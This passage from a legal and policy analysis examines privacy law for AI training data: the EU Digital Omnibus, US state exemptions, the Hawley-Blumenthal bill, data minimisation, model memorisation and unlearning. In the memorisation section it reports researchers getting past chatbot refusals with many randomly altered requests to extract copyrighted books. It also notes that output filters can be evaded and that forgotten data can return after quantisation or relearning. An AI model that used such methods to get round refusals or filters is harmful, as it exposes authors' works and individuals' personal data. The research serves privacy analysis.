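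The member states reversed their position in about five weeks. A draft of 15 April 2026 opposed the new article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as settled. By 21 May, a new draft had restored legitimate interests (Tar and Newman, 2026). Germany and seven other governments then had the June vote postponed because they wanted more time, according to the Czech trade association AAVIT in *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

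The provision is Article 88 bis in the text that the governments agreed on 21 October. Cornelißen explains that the balancing test remains, because the article refers to the existing legitimate interests ground, and that the right to object would apply to AI processing whatever the legal ground. A company could not set out to collect health data or other sensitive data for training, though such data may appear incidentally. The company must delete any it finds or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

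The article on legitimate interests would mostly confirm what many developers already do, but the sensitive data provision could change more. A large scrape of the web is almost certain to contain information about people's health, and a developer now has to argue that each of those people made their own information public. The new text would allow it to argue instead that it did not seek the information and removed what it found.

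A new rule on pseudonymised data could also make licensed datasets easier to use. A company that buys such data and cannot identify the people in it could treat it as not personal, although the seller would still have to treat it as personal.

Noyb reads the agreement very differently. In *AI* (2026), it says that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful, and its founder, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". Noyb also points out that the safeguards repeat duties companies already have. Cornelißen's account of the wording seems more accurate, because a reference to legitimate interests brings in the balancing test. But noyb has a practical point. Once the law says that AI training can be a legitimate interest, a regulator may find it harder to conclude that a particular company's training is not one, and companies would still be the first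 to judge whether their own training qualifies.

Some governments objected too. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real people's data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia thought that a special rule for AI broke the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike (Ströbele Romero 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Only Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final text (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany had pressed for further deregulation and complained mainly about weak protection for trade secrets.

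The European Parliament has not yet settled its position, and its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows the use of data. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection. Members have submitted more than 1,500 amendments. Noyb disputes Salla's economic argument and says American companies would gain most, because few European ones have comparable data or capital.

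### Public information in American law

Most American state laws exclude public information, so the question of balancing doesn't arise for it. Virginia's exclusion, which is typical in its wording, covers government records and any information that a business has a "reasonable basis to believe" is lawfully available to the general public, whether through widely distributed media, from the consumer or from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it. Information stays protected, however, if the consumer has "restricted the information to a specific audience".

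Three features of this wording help AI developers. It depends on what the company reasonably believes, so a person who misunderstood a website's settings may lose protection. It also covers what other people publish about her. And it applies regardless of purpose, so a post she wrote to comfort other patients is exempt whether a company uses it for advertising, background checks or training. Because sensitive data is a subset of personal data, even the opt-in rule for health information does not apply to a public post about an illness.

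The exemption does not cover private messages, purchase histories, records of what people do inside an app, or posts that only friends can see. It also does not cover stolen or leaked files, which are not "lawfully" available even if anyone can download them. California does not treat biometric data as public if a business collected it without the person's knowledge. A 2008 Illinois law requires written consent before a company scans someone's face, and it has no general exception for faces in public photographs. State laws require permission to use these kinds of data, or at least let people opt out of some uses.

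Connecticut requires companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they train on personal data, which could help a customer choose between two email services. But the statute defines personal data in a way that arguably lets a developer that trained only on public web pages answer "no". California's law on training data, in force since January 2026, has a similar weakness. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether these contain personal information, but it borrows a definition that leaves out public information.

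The FTC deals with a different problem, in which a company already holds people's data and later decides to train on it. In a February 2024 post, its staff warned that a company could act unfairly or deceptively if it adopted looser data practices, such as AI training, and told customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The staff relied on older cases, including a 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had rented out customers' details despite promising not to, then rewrote its policy to allow it. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against a genetic testing company.

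The warning is not a rule, and the FTC would have to prove each case under Section 5. It covers data collected under an earlier promise, so a company can still change its terms for future data if it says so clearly. It also does not help people whose words were scraped by someone who never promised them anything.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had earlier wanted licences for high-risk AI, introduced the strongest consent proposal in Congress, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, in July 2025. A month earlier, two federal judges in California had ruled for AI companies, finding that their training on copyrighted books was fair use.

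The bill protects "covered data", which includes personal data and copyrighted works a person has created, whether or not they are registered. It has no general exemption for public information. Such an exemption would defeat much of the bill's purpose, since published books and articles are public.

A company that collects, uses, sells or otherwise exploits covered data without a person's "express, prior consent" would be liable to that person. Training a generative AI system would count as a use. Consent would not count if the company obtained it by deception or coercion. A company also could not require consent as a condition of using a product that does not reasonably need the data. For example, a photo app could not refuse to store people's pictures unless they let it train AI on them.

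*Disclosure.* The company must explain clearly what it wants to do with the data before the person agrees. If it intends to pass the data to other companies, it must name them. A general reference to "partners" deep in a privacy policy would not be enough.

*Remedies.* A person whose data a company misused could sue. She could recover the greatest of her actual losses, three times the company's profits from the misuse, or $1,000, along with punitive damages and legal fees, and a judge could order the company to stop. An arbitration clause or class-action waiver she had accepted in advance would not block the case. The $1,000 minimum matters most for training data, because a person can seldom show what one post was worth or how its use harmed her. If a million people sued together, the minimum alone would come to $1 billion.

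The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not enacted it. If that doesn't change before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Hawley and Blumenthal gave writers and artists a reason to support the bill by covering copyright as well as privacy, but this also brought in the dispute over fair use, which a privacy law alone could avoid. A consent rule for public text would probably also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and marketing use of pharmacy records.

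### Whether consent is possible

AI companies object that nobody can obtain consent from everyone on the web. Billions of pages have no contact details, many authors are anonymous or dead, and a page often mentions people other than its author. To ask them all, a developer would first have to identify them, which means collecting more personal data than it needs for training. The objection is right about a scrape of the whole web, but it is weaker as an argument against any duty at all, because a developer can choose what to collect.

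A developer can instead pay to license data from someone entitled to supply it. In 2024, for example, Reddit agreed to supply its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Google's contract is with Reddit, not with the users. The users accepted Reddit's terms, and many did so years before anyone was selling posts for AI training. A licence from a platform therefore protects the developer better against copyright or access complaints than against privacy complaints, unless the platform has specifically asked its users for permission.

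Filtering avoids the need for permission by removing the personal data. Software can find email addresses, phone numbers and many names, and the EDPB suggests replacing them with fake ones, particularly when the developer does not need the real ones. Software is much worse at finding a story that identifies someone without naming her, such as a post about a rare disease by the only pharmacist in a small town. Strict filters would also remove information that most people want a model to have, including facts about politicians.

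The third alternative is a register of people who do not want their data used. In January 2026, California opened one for data brokers that lets residents send a deletion request to every registered broker at once. A register for AI training would need enough detail to distinguish people with the same name, and developers would have to check it before every training run. It would protect only those who signed up, but they would have to object only once, rather than to each developer separately as with the EDPB's company-run lists.

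Filtering, skipping sites, and a register of refusals could all make a consent rule less disruptive, but only the first two would let a developer comply with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill without asking anyone. A register would not be enough because the bill requires agreement.

### The forum post under each rule

The table applies the three approaches to the forum post by the woman with multiple sclerosis and to two variations on it.

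| What the developer copies | Virginia-style state law | GDPR | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her signed post on an open forum | Exempt as public information; she has no right to object | Allowed only if the developer passes the three-step test and she "manifestly made public" her diagnosis; she can object | Needs her prior consent |
| The same post on a forum for registered members | Probably sensitive data, so needs opt-in consent | Probably unlawful without explicit consent | Needs her prior consent |
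| Her sister's public post naming her and her illness | Probably exempt, unless she had told her sister in confidence | The public-information exception does not fit; the Cologne judges would wait for her to ask for removal | Needs her consent as well as her sister's |

The GDPR's treatment of the open forum is the least certain. The Cologne judges might say that a patient in Lyon has made her diagnosis public by posting it where search engines can find it. A French court could disagree, because she was writing for other patients and had no account with the developer through which she might have learned that it planned to train on her posts. The EDPB suggests excluding websites on sensitive subjects as a safeguard, and a patients' forum would fit that description. A developer that ignored the suggestion would have a weaker case when its interests were weighed against the patient's.

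The American exemption looks narrower when a forum requires registration. A patient in Virginia who had to log in to post has some basis for saying she restricted her words to a specific audience. But if anyone could register in a minute, the developer could argue that the audience was the general public. Only the state's attorney general could sue the developer over the dispute.

The rules differ most clearly in the case of the sister's post. In Virginia, the patient can lose protection because someone else decided to publish. Under the GDPR, she keeps it in principle, but if the Cologne judges are right, she has to discover the post before the ban helps her. Only the bill would give her a claim even if she did nothing before the training, though she would still have to find out about the training to sue.

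## Limits on how much data may be collected and reused

A consent rule lets a company collect data it doesn't need, as long as users agree. A torch app, for example, may collect its users' location if they tap "yes", although a torch works without it. Data minimisation requires a company to collect and use no more personal data than a stated standard allows. A strict version would stop the torch app from collecting location even if every user had agreed, because the app doesn't need it.

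A related duty, purpose limitation, restricts reuse. If a customer gives a shop her address for a delivery, most laws require the shop to ask her again before using it for something unrelated. *Prepared Remarks of Jordan Francis* (2026) traces both duties to a set of privacy principles from the 1970s and early 1980s.

Republicans and Democrats have both put a section headed "data minimization" into their privacy bills, but they disagree about what purpose the data must be necessary for.

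### The wording of four standards

The 2022 and 2024 federal bills, neither of which became law, and Maryland's 2024 statute base their limits on the product or service a person requested. The SECURE Data Act and most state laws base theirs on the purposes a company has disclosed, usually in its privacy policy. The GDPR requires a company to specify its purposes in advance and to keep any reuse compatible with them.

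| Standard | Limit on collection | Limit on reuse | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2024 federal bills | What a requested product or service needs (2022: "reasonably necessary and proportionate"), or one of 17 permitted purposes | Same as for collection | 2022: "strictly necessary"; 2024: consent for most transfers to other companies |
| Maryland | "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a requested product or service | Consent, unless the new purpose is necessary to or "compatible with" the disclosed ones | "strictly necessary" for the requested product; no sale |
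| SECURE Data Act and most state laws | "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose "as disclosed to the consumer" | Consent, unless the new purpose is necessary to or compatible with the disclosed one | Consent |
| GDPR | "limited to what is necessary" for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" | No use "incompatible" with those purposes | Banned unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent |

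Every row of the table uses the word "necessary", but the disclosed-purpose test gives the company the most control over what it means. Under that test, a weather app could collect location data to sell advertising if its privacy policy mentioned advertising. Under Maryland's rule, the app could collect location data to produce a local forecast, but to collect it for advertising, the company would have to argue that advertising was part of providing the forecast.

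Francis (2025), in *Data Minimization's Substantive Turn*, warns against assuming that the state laws work like the GDPR, because their wording is similar but they do not require a legal ground. In most American states, disclosing a purpose is generally enough to make it lawful. Fourteen of the 19 state laws passed by 2024 use this test, and three (Iowa, Rhode Island and Utah) have no general minimisation duty. California also requires that a disclosed purpose match what people would reasonably expect, fit the context in which the company collected the data, or have their consent.

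### Ten years of photographs

Suppose a company opened a photo-sharing app in 2016 and promised in its policy to use pictures to run and improve the service. It now wants to train a model that generates images from written descriptions, and to sell access to it. Most American laws exempt pictures that users posted for everyone to see, so the harder question is whether the company may train on pictures they shared only with friends.

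Under the 2022 and 2024 federal bills, the company probably could not have used its users' pictures to build an image generator. No user had requested a generator, so the company would have needed one of the permitted purposes. The 2022 bill allowed a company to improve the product for which it had collected the data, which might have covered a better search tool inside the app but probably not a separate product. That bill also treated photographs kept for private use as sensitive. Neither bill made consent a general way around the limit. The company might have added the generator to the app and argued that anyone who switched it on had requested it, but it would still have had to explain why it needed that person's pictures when it could license others.

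In Maryland, the company could use some of the pictures if it asked first. The state's collection limit does little about a ten-year archive. Certain duties do not apply to processing before 1 April 2026, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024). But training would be new processing, so the reuse rule applies, and a promise to improve the service does not clearly cover a model sold to outsiders.

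Even with consent, the company could use sensitive pictures only if they were strictly necessary for a service the user had requested. The statute does not count a photograph as biometric data. The text on the Maryland General Assembly's website also excludes data generated from a photograph, unless a company generates it to identify a specific person. Face templates that the app uses to suggest names for tagging would therefore count as sensitive. It is much less clear whether a picture of a woman in a headscarf "reveals" her religion. If it does, the company would have to search a decade of uploads for pictures that show signs of religion and exclude them. The friends in the pictures may never have requested anything from the app, so a strict reading could make it hard even to store sensitive pictures of them. The attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each violation and $25,000 for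 each repeated one.

Under the SECURE Data Act and most state laws, the company could probably train on many of the pictures, and might not need consent. It would first have to decide whether training was compatible with the purposes it had disclosed. Most state laws do not define "compatible", as the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2024), a think tank at a law firm, points out. If training was not compatible, the company would need consent. For pictures uploaded in future, it could add AI training to its policy, but it would still need consent for sensitive data.

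An exception in the bill might remove even these limits. The *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, does not restrict using personal data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology". Null (2026) concludes in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* that this exempts any data processed for AI training. EFF, a digital rights group, also thinks people could not stop a company from using their data this way. Both oppose the bill. Their reading is plausible, but a court might decide that training a model for sale is not "internal research". Many state laws have a similar exception. Connecticut's covers only processing that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the research, a condition missing from the federal clause. According to FPF's *Contextualizing the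 Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, the bill's definition of biometric data would also exclude face data generated from photographs, even if a company used it to identify someone.

Under the GDPR, the company would probably need consent to train this model. To decide whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, it must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, what could happen to the people concerned, and what safeguards it has. Selling an image generator has little connection to showing holiday pictures to friends. A model that sorted each user's own albums would be more likely to be compatible, though the company would still have to tell users before it started. The company could also argue that training is scientific research, which the GDPR treats as a compatible use under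 certain safeguards, but it is unsettled how far that covers commercial development.

### What a general-purpose model needs

Necessity is easiest to judge when the purpose is narrow. A company that builds a spam filter can test whether the filter catches less spam without the senders' names. But a general-purpose model is meant to translate letters, explain tax rules and do things nobody has thought of yet, and almost any text might help with one of them. The rule excludes almost nothing if "necessary" means useful for some future task, but it could exclude almost everything if the word means indispensable, since one post makes no noticeable difference to a model trained on billions.

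The French privacy regulator, the CNIL, has taken a fairly permissive view. In February 2025 it said that a developer who cannot foresee every application may instead describe the type of system and its main expected functions. It also said that data minimisation does not rule out very large training sets, though developers should select and clean the data to avoid using personal data unnecessarily.

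Maryland's rule is harder to apply to such a model because the data must serve a product that a particular person requested. Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland* tells businesses to judge what is necessary by how a reasonable consumer would expect them to use the data. Francis told Vermont legislators in February 2026 that this test moves Maryland closer to California. No regulator had then enforced Maryland's law or the similar ones in Washington and New York. The protection could also shrink without any change in the law, because if most apps begin training on their users' pictures, a reasonable consumer may come to expect it.

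A company can also define its product broadly. The photo app could call itself an "AI creativity service" and claim that training was part of what its users had requested. New York's attorney general addressed this problem in guidance on a law that protects minors' data. Under the guidance, as Francis describes it, the product must be one that a reasonable user would expect, and a company cannot escape the law simply by marketing tracking for personalised advertising as part of its core service. Maryland could take a similar approach but has not said whether it will.

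It is also unclear whether clicking "I agree" counts as a request. If it does, companies could use a pop-up to get permission for training, and the rule would lead to more consent forms even though it was meant to reduce reliance on consent. Maryland's law defines "process" to include collection, so a company could argue that consent lets it collect ordinary data beyond what the product needs. A court might instead hold that the specific limit on collection prevails.

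These interpretations matter most to companies that do not already have the data. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* says the rule for ordinary personal data keeps the status quo. That seems wrong about collection, which no longer depends on what the company discloses, but largely right about reuse. A company with ten years of lawfully collected pictures has more freedom than a new competitor that must collect its own.

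### Training without personal data

A developer can hardly claim to need personal data if its model works just as well without it. Francis suggests that developers could sometimes use public information, deidentified data or synthetic (artificially generated) data instead.

For some tasks, image models lose little accuracy when they are trained on pictures with blurred faces. In 2022 Kaiyu Yang and colleagues at Princeton and Stanford blurred the faces in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures used to train object-recognition software. Faces appeared in 17 per cent of the pictures, although very few of the labels describe people. Models trained on the blurred pictures lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy overall, with larger losses for objects that often overlap with faces, such as masks. A company that wants to recognise furniture or dogs would therefore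 struggle to show that it needs faces. The photo app has a stronger case, because a generator trained only on blurred faces could hardly learn to draw clear ones.

For text, the evidence is less direct. In 2025 Dongyang Fan and colleagues in Switzerland compared small language models trained with and without pages from websites that block AI crawlers. General knowledge barely changed, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the major publishers' pages were missing. Websites usually block crawlers for reasons other than their readers' privacy, so the study mainly shows that a model can lose a good deal of text without much harm. It did not test removing everything linkable to a person, which would include biographies, court reports and most news.

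Some personal data also helps developers make their models fairer. For example, a company may need to know people's ethnicity to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. Francis reports that critics think consent requirements could hinder this testing, and suggests that a necessity rule could relieve companies that find those requirements too burdensome.

### The dispute over the SECURE Data Act

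EPIC's main objection to the federal bill is that its minimisation clause "is not new and would not actually protect privacy at all" (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026). Fitzgerald argued that the clause rewards companies for listing as many purposes as possible, in the broadest terms. Her eight-year-old's soccer leagues each require an app with no "disagree" button, and she asked whether she should keep him from playing because she does not want her data used to train AI. She also quoted Connecticut's attorney general, who had called that state's similar rule an "exploitable standard" and recommended Maryland's instead.

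Supporters of the bill stress certainty for businesses and room for beneficial uses. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, said the United States was competing with China to regulate, not with Europe, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Paul Lekas and Anton van Seventer made a fuller case against a necessity test in an October 2024 article that called the 2024 bill a "hidden AI ban". They warned that a law permitting only predetermined uses would have unforeseen and potentially disastrous consequences for American technology. The 2022 bill illustrates their point, because its list of permitted purposes did not include training a general-purpose model. The House committee approved that list four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

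EPIC's claim is slightly overstated. Under a disclosed-purpose test, a company must commit to its purposes in advance, and a regulator can still challenge data that isn't necessary for them. People in states with no privacy law would gain that protection. But the test would do little to limit AI training, since a company can disclose training as a purpose for new data and may be able to rely on the research exception for old data. The industry's argument is strongest against a fixed list of permitted uses, and a legislature could avoid that problem and still keep the necessity test.

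Some Republicans at the hearing also had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted a "blatant opt-in" before companies share people's data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls through policies and clicks "yes" automatically, a reason to doubt that consent protects anyone.

### A possible compromise

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit where Francis works, has outlined ways to combine a necessity rule with more flexibility. Kerry, of the Brookings Institution, cites its proposals as a possible balance between effective minimisation and useful data practices. Francis starts from the limit in Maryland's law and sets out four ways to loosen it, without choosing between them:

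- Regulators could read "necessary" generously, guided by what people reasonably expect.
- The law could list permitted purposes, with a category for similar uses or a power for the FTC to add new ones.
- A company could go beyond the requested service if the benefits outweighed the risks and it took suitable precautions.
- A company could ask for consent to anything the service does not need.

The second option would answer the complaint about unforeseen uses most directly, because the FTC could add a purpose for AI training and attach conditions such as blurring faces. It would require the industry to trust the FTC to add purposes quickly and privacy groups to trust it not to add too many. The balancing option would work much like Europe's legitimate interests test, and the photo app might not learn whether it had done enough until a regulator investigated.

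## Personal data inside a trained model, and how to delete it

Consent and minimisation rules mostly apply before a developer trains a model. Someone who learns afterwards that a developer used her data will probably ask the developer to delete it. Removing a web page from a stored dataset is fairly easy, but the model trained on that page still exists. The developer may also have to change the model if its weights count as personal data, but regulators disagree about whether they do. Even where the law might require a change, engineers have no cheap and reliable way to remove one person's data from a trained model.

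### How much a model memorises

A model's weights can hold only a small part of its training text. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits about their training data per weight. At that rate, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 60 terabytes of text, so the model could have kept well under 0.1% of that text, even with good compression.

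However, some passages survive almost intact. Researchers usually look for them by prompting a model to reproduce its training text, a method called extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 word for word.

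This test can miss leaks that matter for privacy. If a model reveals a woman's diagnosis in words that differ from the training text, the test does not detect memorisation, but the harm to her is the same. Another method, membership inference, estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, often from how confidently the model predicts it. Revealing that a person's record was in the data can itself breach their privacy if, for instance, the dataset contained only the records of patients at one clinic.

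Early studies that extracted training data used small models. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one document. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Carlini and others, which found that memorisation increased with model size, the number of times a passage was repeated in the data and the length of the prompt. Later in 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data.

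The strongest recent evidence comes from books. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues extracted whole copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Ahmed and colleagues then tried the same with four commercial chatbot models in August and September 2025, which was harder because companies train such models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may filter the answers. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply matched the book closely enough, they kept asking for more. They then compared the result with the book, counting only long, nearly identical passages.

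Given a plain request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at first refused, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request. Claude produced 95.8 per cent of the book after 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter, having produced 4.0 per cent of the book. These were the best results for each model. Across the eleven copyrighted books the researchers tried, most experiments recovered 10 per cent or less.

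The companies have since released newer models, and the researchers did not test personal data. A famous novel is also unusually easy to memorise, because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generate a passage about 1,000 times more often if it appears ten times in the training data than if it appears once. A post on a patients' forum may appear only once, so the chance that a model can reproduce it is probably low. But Carlini's GPT-2 examples show that one appearance can be enough, and the person who wrote the post has no easy way to find out whether a model has memorised it.

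### Whether the weights are personal data

The data protection authority (DPA) in Hamburg has taken the firmest position that a trained language model contains no personal data. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) relies first on how models break up text. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") enters a model as fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model has no entry for Mia Müller, only numbers that make "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those relates to a particular person or their property. In the regulator's view, the fragments and the numbers connecting them do not.

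The Hamburg regulator also considered whether someone could extract personal data from a model. Under European case law, the test is whether someone could identify a person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The regulator thought extraction would usually fail this test, since it takes expertise, may break German law, and requires access to the original training data to check that the model has not just guessed correctly.

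If Hamburg is right, people could demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, because the violation would have ended with the training.

The argument from fragments seems too strong. A spreadsheet also stores a name as a series of numbers, one for each letter, and no single letter identifies anyone. The important question is whether the stored numbers together can give the information back. The argument from effort is less persuasive now than in 2024, because Ahmed and colleagues needed no special technique for two of their four models. A person checking for her own forum post also doesn't need the training data, because she knows what she wrote. Still, Hamburg is right that a correct statement about someone does not prove that the model memorised a document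 about them.

German authorities disagree. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the regulator in Baden-Württemberg wrote in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable through the numbers an AI system uses to encode data. In November 2025, a Munich court held in a copyright case that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models can be infringing copies, even before anyone prompts the models for them. OpenAI appealed, and copyright law applies a different definition from privacy law, but the court accepted that a model's weights can contain a text.

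In its December 2024 opinion, which also sets out the legitimate interests test, the EDPB declined either to treat every model trained on personal data as personal data or to exempt all models. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from it, or obtain that data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, taking into account cost and the technology available.

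Context matters under this test. A hospital's internal model that twenty employees can use may pass, even though the same model would fail if the hospital published it. A model whose purpose is to reproduce information about someone in its training data, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate her voice, can never pass.

The developer has to supply the evidence that its model is anonymous. Regulators can look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed personal data before training and how the model performed against known attacks. Passing those tests proves resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. If the records do not let a regulator confirm that the model is anonymous, the regulator may find that the developer has broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

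A chatbot trained on a large scrape of the web would struggle to meet this standard, because the risk must be insignificant for each of perhaps hundreds of millions of people. The EDPB does not draw that conclusion and left the decision on each model to national regulators. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, was still collecting views in the summer of 2025, according to its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

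The EDPB's answer also determines what happens to a model trained without a legal ground:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators decide case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful too.
- If another company uses such a model, it should have checked how the developer obtained the data, for example whether the data came from a breach or a court had already found a violation.
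- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier violation does not affect later use. A regulator can still punish the training.

The last case gives developers a reason to invest in anonymity, but it could also reward a company that trains a model unlawfully and anonymizes it afterwards. Regulators can respond by ordering the company to delete part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. They must consider whether a lesser remedy, such as retraining, would be enough.

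California settled the question by statute, though less clearly than its legislature first intended. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes a June 2024 draft under which personal information could exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared a language model to a zip file. She argued that if a business compressed customers' records into a model and gave it to a buyer, privacy law should treat that like sending a compressed spreadsheet. Industry groups replied that weights are mathematical values from which nobody can retrieve anything identifiable, but the extraction studies contradict this. Their more serious objection was that deletion requests would be difficult or impossible to carry out. The committee listed sixteen organisations against the bill and none in favour.

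Bauer-Kahan agreed to replace the reference to weights. The final text, which took effect in January 2025, covers "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Mahoney (2024) told the board of the state's privacy agency that its staff thought the bill merely restated existing law. But a "system" can include the filters and user interface around a model. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that this leaves unclear whether the model alone contains personal information. If it does, they note, a company that licenses a model would have the same duties as one that licenses a large database of people.

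Another amendment probably matters more for web data. Bauer-Kahan dropped a clause that would have ended the exemption for public information when a company gathered it by automated scraping. She did so after opponents argued that information is still public when a machine collects it, and raised First Amendment objections.

### Ways to delete one person's data

A developer that receives a valid deletion request can do four things, which differ greatly in cost.

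Removing the data from the training dataset is the cheapest and least disputed step, since a stored web page about a person is clearly personal data. The developer has to find every copy, including reposts and quotations, and stop its crawler from collecting the page again. This keeps the data out of future models but doesn't change the existing one.

*The developer can retrain the model without the deleted data.* A model trained from scratch on the remaining data cannot have memorised the deleted page. Retraining is the strongest proof of deletion a developer can offer, but it is very expensive. Stanford University's AI Index estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train GPT-4 cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. No company could retrain for each request. A company could collect requests and apply them all to the next model it was going to train anyway, but the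 old model would remain in use for months. If the developer had published the weights, copies would remain on other people's computers indefinitely.

In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to delete data with less retraining. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. But each model learns from less data and usually performs worse, which makes the method unattractive for large language models.

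In *unlearning*, the developer tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. In one common method, the developer briefly trains the model to do badly on the text it should forget, while also training it on other text to preserve its general ability. This takes far less computing than retraining the model from scratch. The developer then checks whether the model still completes the deleted passages or answers questions about them.

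Passing that check does not prove that the data is gone. Most companies compress a model before putting it into service by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, which is called quantisation. Suppose the permitted values are 0.10 and 0.20, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.12 to 0.13. Both numbers round to 0.10, so the compressed model has the same weight as it would without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the general rule that a change smaller than half the distance between permitted values can disappear. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), unlearning might change each weight of an 8-billion-weight Llama model by about one millionth, while the distance between permitted values is more than 800 times as large as that change.

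Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability still had, on average, 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to 4 bits per weight, which allows only 16 values, they had 83 per cent. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model with three datasets. Forgotten content returned after 4-bit compression, even in models that had passed an audit beforehand, but not after 8-bit compression. No method did all three of removing the content reliably, keeping it removed after compression and leaving the model useful.

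Newer methods do better. With the one in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for word-for-word recall of news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100 after 4-bit compression, and the score for books stayed below 1. Scores on questions about the content were higher, at 28.8 for news and 25.5 for books. A model that has never seen an article can still guess some of the answers, so these scores don't necessarily mean the method failed. But this makes it hard to show that a model has lost a fact and not just the passage that contained it.

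Researchers can also test for relearning. They split the supposedly forgotten data into two non-overlapping parts, train the model briefly on one, and check whether it can then answer questions about the other. If the model has really recovered the data, it should improve more on these questions than on unrelated ones, so *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compares the two. Only someone who can train the model further can recover data this way, so the risk is greatest when a developer publishes the model's weights.

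A developer can block the output without changing the weights, by adding a filter that stops the chatbot from discussing a named person. This is quick and cheap, and OpenAI already lets people ask for their personal data to be removed from ChatGPT's answers. But the filter also blocks answers about other people with the same name, and users may get around it by describing the person instead. It offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without it.

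Francis and colleagues observe that a company that uses blocking must also permanently keep some of the person's information to recognise and suppress it. If the model legally contains her data, a filter might therefore not count as deletion. It probably would in California, because an analysis prepared for the state Assembly in August 2024 listed filtering among the ways to comply with a deletion request, along with removing the data before training, training the model further and changing its weights directly.

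### Differential privacy

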